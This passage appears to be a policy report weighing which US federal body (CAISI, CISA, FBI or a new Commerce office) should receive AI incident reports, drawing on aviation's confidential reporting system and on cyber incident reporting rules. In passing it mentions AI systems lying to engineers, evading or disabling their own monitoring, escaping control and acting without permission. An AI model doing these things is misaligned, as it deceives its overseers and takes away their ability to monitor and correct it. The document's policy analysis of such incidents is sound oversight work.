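A developer could instead report a cyberattack to CISA, a crime to the FBI and a faulty medical product to the FDA. The R Street Institute's *R Street highlights potential CISA role in managing 'agentic' AI deployment risks* describes a paper in which Wong and Saade come close to this position. They want CISA to work with sector regulators and industry to share information about AI agents, including anonymized incident reports.

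This would send reports to people who know the industry concerned, without requiring a new office. But the developer would have to diagnose the incident before it knew where to report it. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose agent had attacked it. And some incidents, such as the San Francisco company's, fall under no agency's powers.

#### State offices as the front door

Cal OES and New York's new office could keep receiving reports and forward them to a federal body by agreed deadlines, as health departments do with disease reports. No known policy paper defends this as a permanent design for frontier AI. The closest is Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). Wei and Heim describe their framework as "federated", meaning that government, industry and nonprofits would all use one reporting standard so that separate offices could compare reports.

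The state route makes sense as a stopgap because officials could sign a forwarding agreement without waiting for Congress. As a permanent arrangement, it would add a delay and an extra copy of each sensitive report, and the federal government would still depend on the states' narrow definitions.

#### Voluntary contact alone

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the best case for voluntary sharing, though it does not reject mandatory reports. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, and that voluntary channels are better for near-misses and early warning signs.

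In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information with each other about flaws in their models, threats to them and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum reports that this has led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no examples. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also found that the details of how the agreement is used are unclear. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

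The government has been slow to build its own voluntary channel. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials were considering several options for an AI information-sharing center but had no timeline. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said officials wanted to get the center right so that the industry would not feel the need to create a parallel group.

Evidence from medicine suggests that voluntary contact would miss many incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers that are legally required to report. Some of those manufacturers might have reported without the requirement, but it would be risky to count on that.

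### Comparing the candidates

CAISI arguably has the most technical skill of the candidate agencies, and companies already let its staff test their models. Companies may also find it the easiest agency to confide in because it cannot punish anyone. But it is not known to have anyone on duty at night, and the planned move of senior officials to the White House could weaken it.

CISA has experience with emergencies and a channel for receiving reports. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report whose proposal would make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centers. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would also give the industry access to more federal services.

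However, CISA's expertise covers only part of the problem. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA distinguishes control incidents, whose source is an AI system, from cyber incidents, whose target is a computer system or its information. An agent could cause a control incident by moving money or operating machinery without permission, even if it hacked nothing. On its new form, CISA asks for details based on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of hackers' techniques, according to Mascellino. The catalog would be little help in describing a model that had lied to an engineer.

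The White House also left CISA out of its AI task force. Experts warned that this could make it harder for the group to work with critical infrastructure operators, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). If an AI agent were attacking power companies, CISA would be the natural agency to warn them.

Developers might also worry about how CISA handles sensitive information. Its acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT in 2025, according to a Politico story in AI Incident Database's *CISA Acting Director Reportedly Uploaded Sensitive Government Documents to Public ChatGPT Instance* (2026). Automated warnings flagged the uploads, and one official's mistake is weak evidence about a whole agency. But it is an awkward precedent for an office that would hold reports of AI companies' weaknesses.

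The FBI is best equipped to handle classified evidence and pursue criminals, but it would be a poor sole recipient because many AI incidents involve no obvious crime.

A new office, like the one the FRONTIER Act would create in the Commerce Department, could combine technical staff with legal powers. It would need time to hire people and get them security clearances.

The Pentagon is another possibility, since one of its officials, Emil Michael, is designing the White House's disclosure process. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a separate draft that would combine incident reports, software flaws and protected disclosures in one system for the Defense Department. But a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was in 2026, might not want to report its failures there.

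The table compares the four main candidates. The entries on willingness to confide are judgments, because nobody is known to have surveyed the companies.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Power to act | Security clearance | Speed | Companies' willingness to confide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong on frontier models | Advice and voluntary testing | Number of cleared staff not public | No known round-the-clock desk | Probably high |
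| CISA | Strong on cyberattacks, weaker on model behavior | Mostly advice and help | Many cleared staff | Takes calls at any hour | Moderate |
| FBI | Strong on cybercrime and weapons, weaker on model behavior | Can investigate crimes and seek warrants | All employees need top secret clearance | Takes calls at any hour | High for victims, low for a company at fault |
| New Commerce office | Depends on hiring; could absorb CAISI | Whatever Congress grants | Staff would need clearances | Months to set up | Depends on how it may use reports |

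Until Congress creates an office, it would be sensible for CISA to receive the reports and for CAISI to keep experts available to interpret them. Both agencies would alert the FBI whenever a crime was possible. The 2016 presidential directive already requires agencies to notify each other about cyber incidents, and a new directive could extend that requirement to other AI incidents. But a new directive could not force companies to report, and a later president could revoke it.

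Whichever office receives the reports would also need to prepare before the first emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) suggests studying what the government would have to know to halt a dangerous system quickly, such as where the major AI data centers are and how to shut one down.

### Should the recipient be able to punish?

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

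*NASA ASRS Reports*, by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to a 1974 crash investigation that revealed poor information sharing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975, and that August it arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA expected pilots to tell NASA more because NASA, unlike the FAA, does not regulate them.

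#### How the aviation system works

Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA. The form has a strip with the pilot's name and contact details so that NASA's staff can ask questions. They then stamp the strip and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and remove anything else in the report that could identify the pilot. If the report describes an urgent danger, NASA promptly sends the FAA a version without names.

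The FAA generally may not use a pilot's report, or information derived from it, to take action against that pilot. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The pilot does not get complete immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, such as from air traffic controllers, it can still investigate and find a violation. It will waive the fine or license suspension only if all of these conditions are met:

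- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The protection also does not cover reports of accidents or crimes. NASA sends reports of crimes, such as hijacking, bomb threats and drug running, to the Justice Department and the FAA. It sends reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It leaves the names in both kinds of report.

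#### What would carry over to AI?

The exceptions limit how much of the aviation system could apply to the state laws' critical safety incidents. Three of the four categories of incident involve actual harm, so they resemble the accidents whose reports NASA passes on with names attached. The aviation system is better suited to reports of near-misses, or to reports from an engineer who notices an AI model evading its monitoring before anyone is hurt.

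Returning the strip that identifies the reporter, as NASA does, would cause problems for AI incident reports. NASA can learn from thousands of anonymous reports about similar mistakes, but officials trying to understand a deceptive model would probably need to go back to the company and examine the model.

The aviation system has received more than two million reports, but copying it does not guarantee success. Wei and Heim describe a similar program for railroads, also run by NASA, which only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical information. Labor unions also help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but AI companies have almost no unions.

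The threat of enforcement may also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite research finding that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad.

Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite rules. AI developers could be required to report serious incidents to an office with power to act, while companies and their employees could voluntarily report near-misses to CAISI. The law would have to stop CAISI from telling regulators who filed the voluntary reports, except in cases of crime or serious harm.

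Congress could also punish companies for hiding incidents while limiting how regulators use honest reports. CIRCIA combines a duty to report with protections of this kind. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbors", which protect companies that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes similar protection from liability, and suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit that is gradually returned if they take part in good faith. As in aviation, the protection should not cover deliberate wrongdoing.

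### Would another reporting duty add to the confusion?

Companies already complain about having to report the same cyber incident to several federal agencies. When Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, it told the Department of Homeland Security to study the overlap. Leaders of 33 departments and agencies contributed to the study, according to *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023).

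In a September 2023 study, the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Of these, 45 were in effect across 22 agencies and seven were proposals. According to Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days. Agencies also used different terms for serious harm and wanted reports in different formats. Some communications companies had to report one incident to the same regulator under two rules.

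The department made eight recommendations, mainly that agencies adopt a common definition of a reportable incident, a standard 72-hour deadline and a shared form. It also recommended that agencies look for ways to share reports with each other and let companies add information later. The department asked Congress to remove legal obstacles to a common system, fund the collection and sharing of reports, and exempt those reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

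Progress since then has been slow. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), from Congress's audit office, found that the department had met its CIRCIA deadlines to that point but still faced challenges in aligning the rules. CISA's rule is still unfinished. In February 2026 the agency asked for more comments on the rule's scope and burden and scheduled public meetings for March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency to Hold Town Halls On Data Breach Reporting Changes* (2026). No known law fulfills the department's three requests to Congress.

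This history is a good reason to settle the design of AI reporting before many agencies write their own rules. A single office could accept one report and send it to every agency entitled to it, if the law counted that report as meeting the company's other reporting duties. But like CIRCIA's rule, the common definition of a cyber incident would leave out AI help with a biological weapon.

### Other objections to a federal recipient

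#### Are there enough incidents?

If only a few events a year meet the state laws' definition, a large office would have little to do unless it also studied near-misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm, and 82 percent caused none. Nobody knows whether AI incidents have a similar ratio, but the escapes of 2026 suggest that many more events are worth studying than the state laws cover.

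Even so, the objection is a good argument against a large separate agency. A small team inside an existing agency could test models and run emergency drills during quiet periods.

#### Would the reports attract spies?

A collection of reports about how to steal model weights or evade monitoring would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of security weaknesses can be risky, but that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning from them.

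The desk could reduce the security risk by collecting less. A first notice needs to explain what happened and whether the danger continues, but not the full method of attack. Cleared experts could examine the rest at the company. This would work only if the company kept the evidence, so it is important that the law specify what data developers must preserve, as GovAI recommends. A federal desk would still be a target, but so are the developers, state offices and several federal agencies that might otherwise each hold a copy.

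#### Could officials misuse the reports?

An administration could leak a report to hurt a company it disliked, or ignore one that embarrassed a company it favored. This concern is serious when the White House both negotiates with developers and wants reports of their failures. Wei and Heim argue that agencies without regulatory powers tend to be better protected from political pressure, although no law protects CAISI's independence.

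Congress could limit who may see a report and for what purpose, and have an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) check that officials followed those limits. It could also require the desk to send urgent reports to committee leaders from both parties, which would make the reports harder to suppress but easier to leak. No design can rule out misuse, but informal phone calls to the White House offer less protection, because there may be no record of what officials did with the warning.

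#### Would urgent cases get lost?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in a narrow rule, but independent researchers have a related concern. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that large numbers of automated alerts already place a heavy burden on the people who check them. Ortega's definition could add to that burden, because even a minor event might weaken some claim in a long national security case.

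Vague rules can also produce too few reports. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear federal rules on disclosing safety defects. One company denied that a problem was a safety issue and later recalled its cars because of it.

A short first notice could help with both problems. Developers could use it to report whether the model is still out of control, whether anyone is in danger and whether other companies may have the same weakness. The desk would call back immediately about urgent cases and leave the others until morning. Developers could send a fuller analysis later, which would also address the Forum's complaint that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports.

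GovAI wants to make reporting near-misses mandatory, while the Forum prefers voluntary channels. Congress could require reports of a few clearly defined near-misses, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring during ordinary work, and leave the rest voluntary.

The desk should also take reports from people outside the companies, though this would add to its workload. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.
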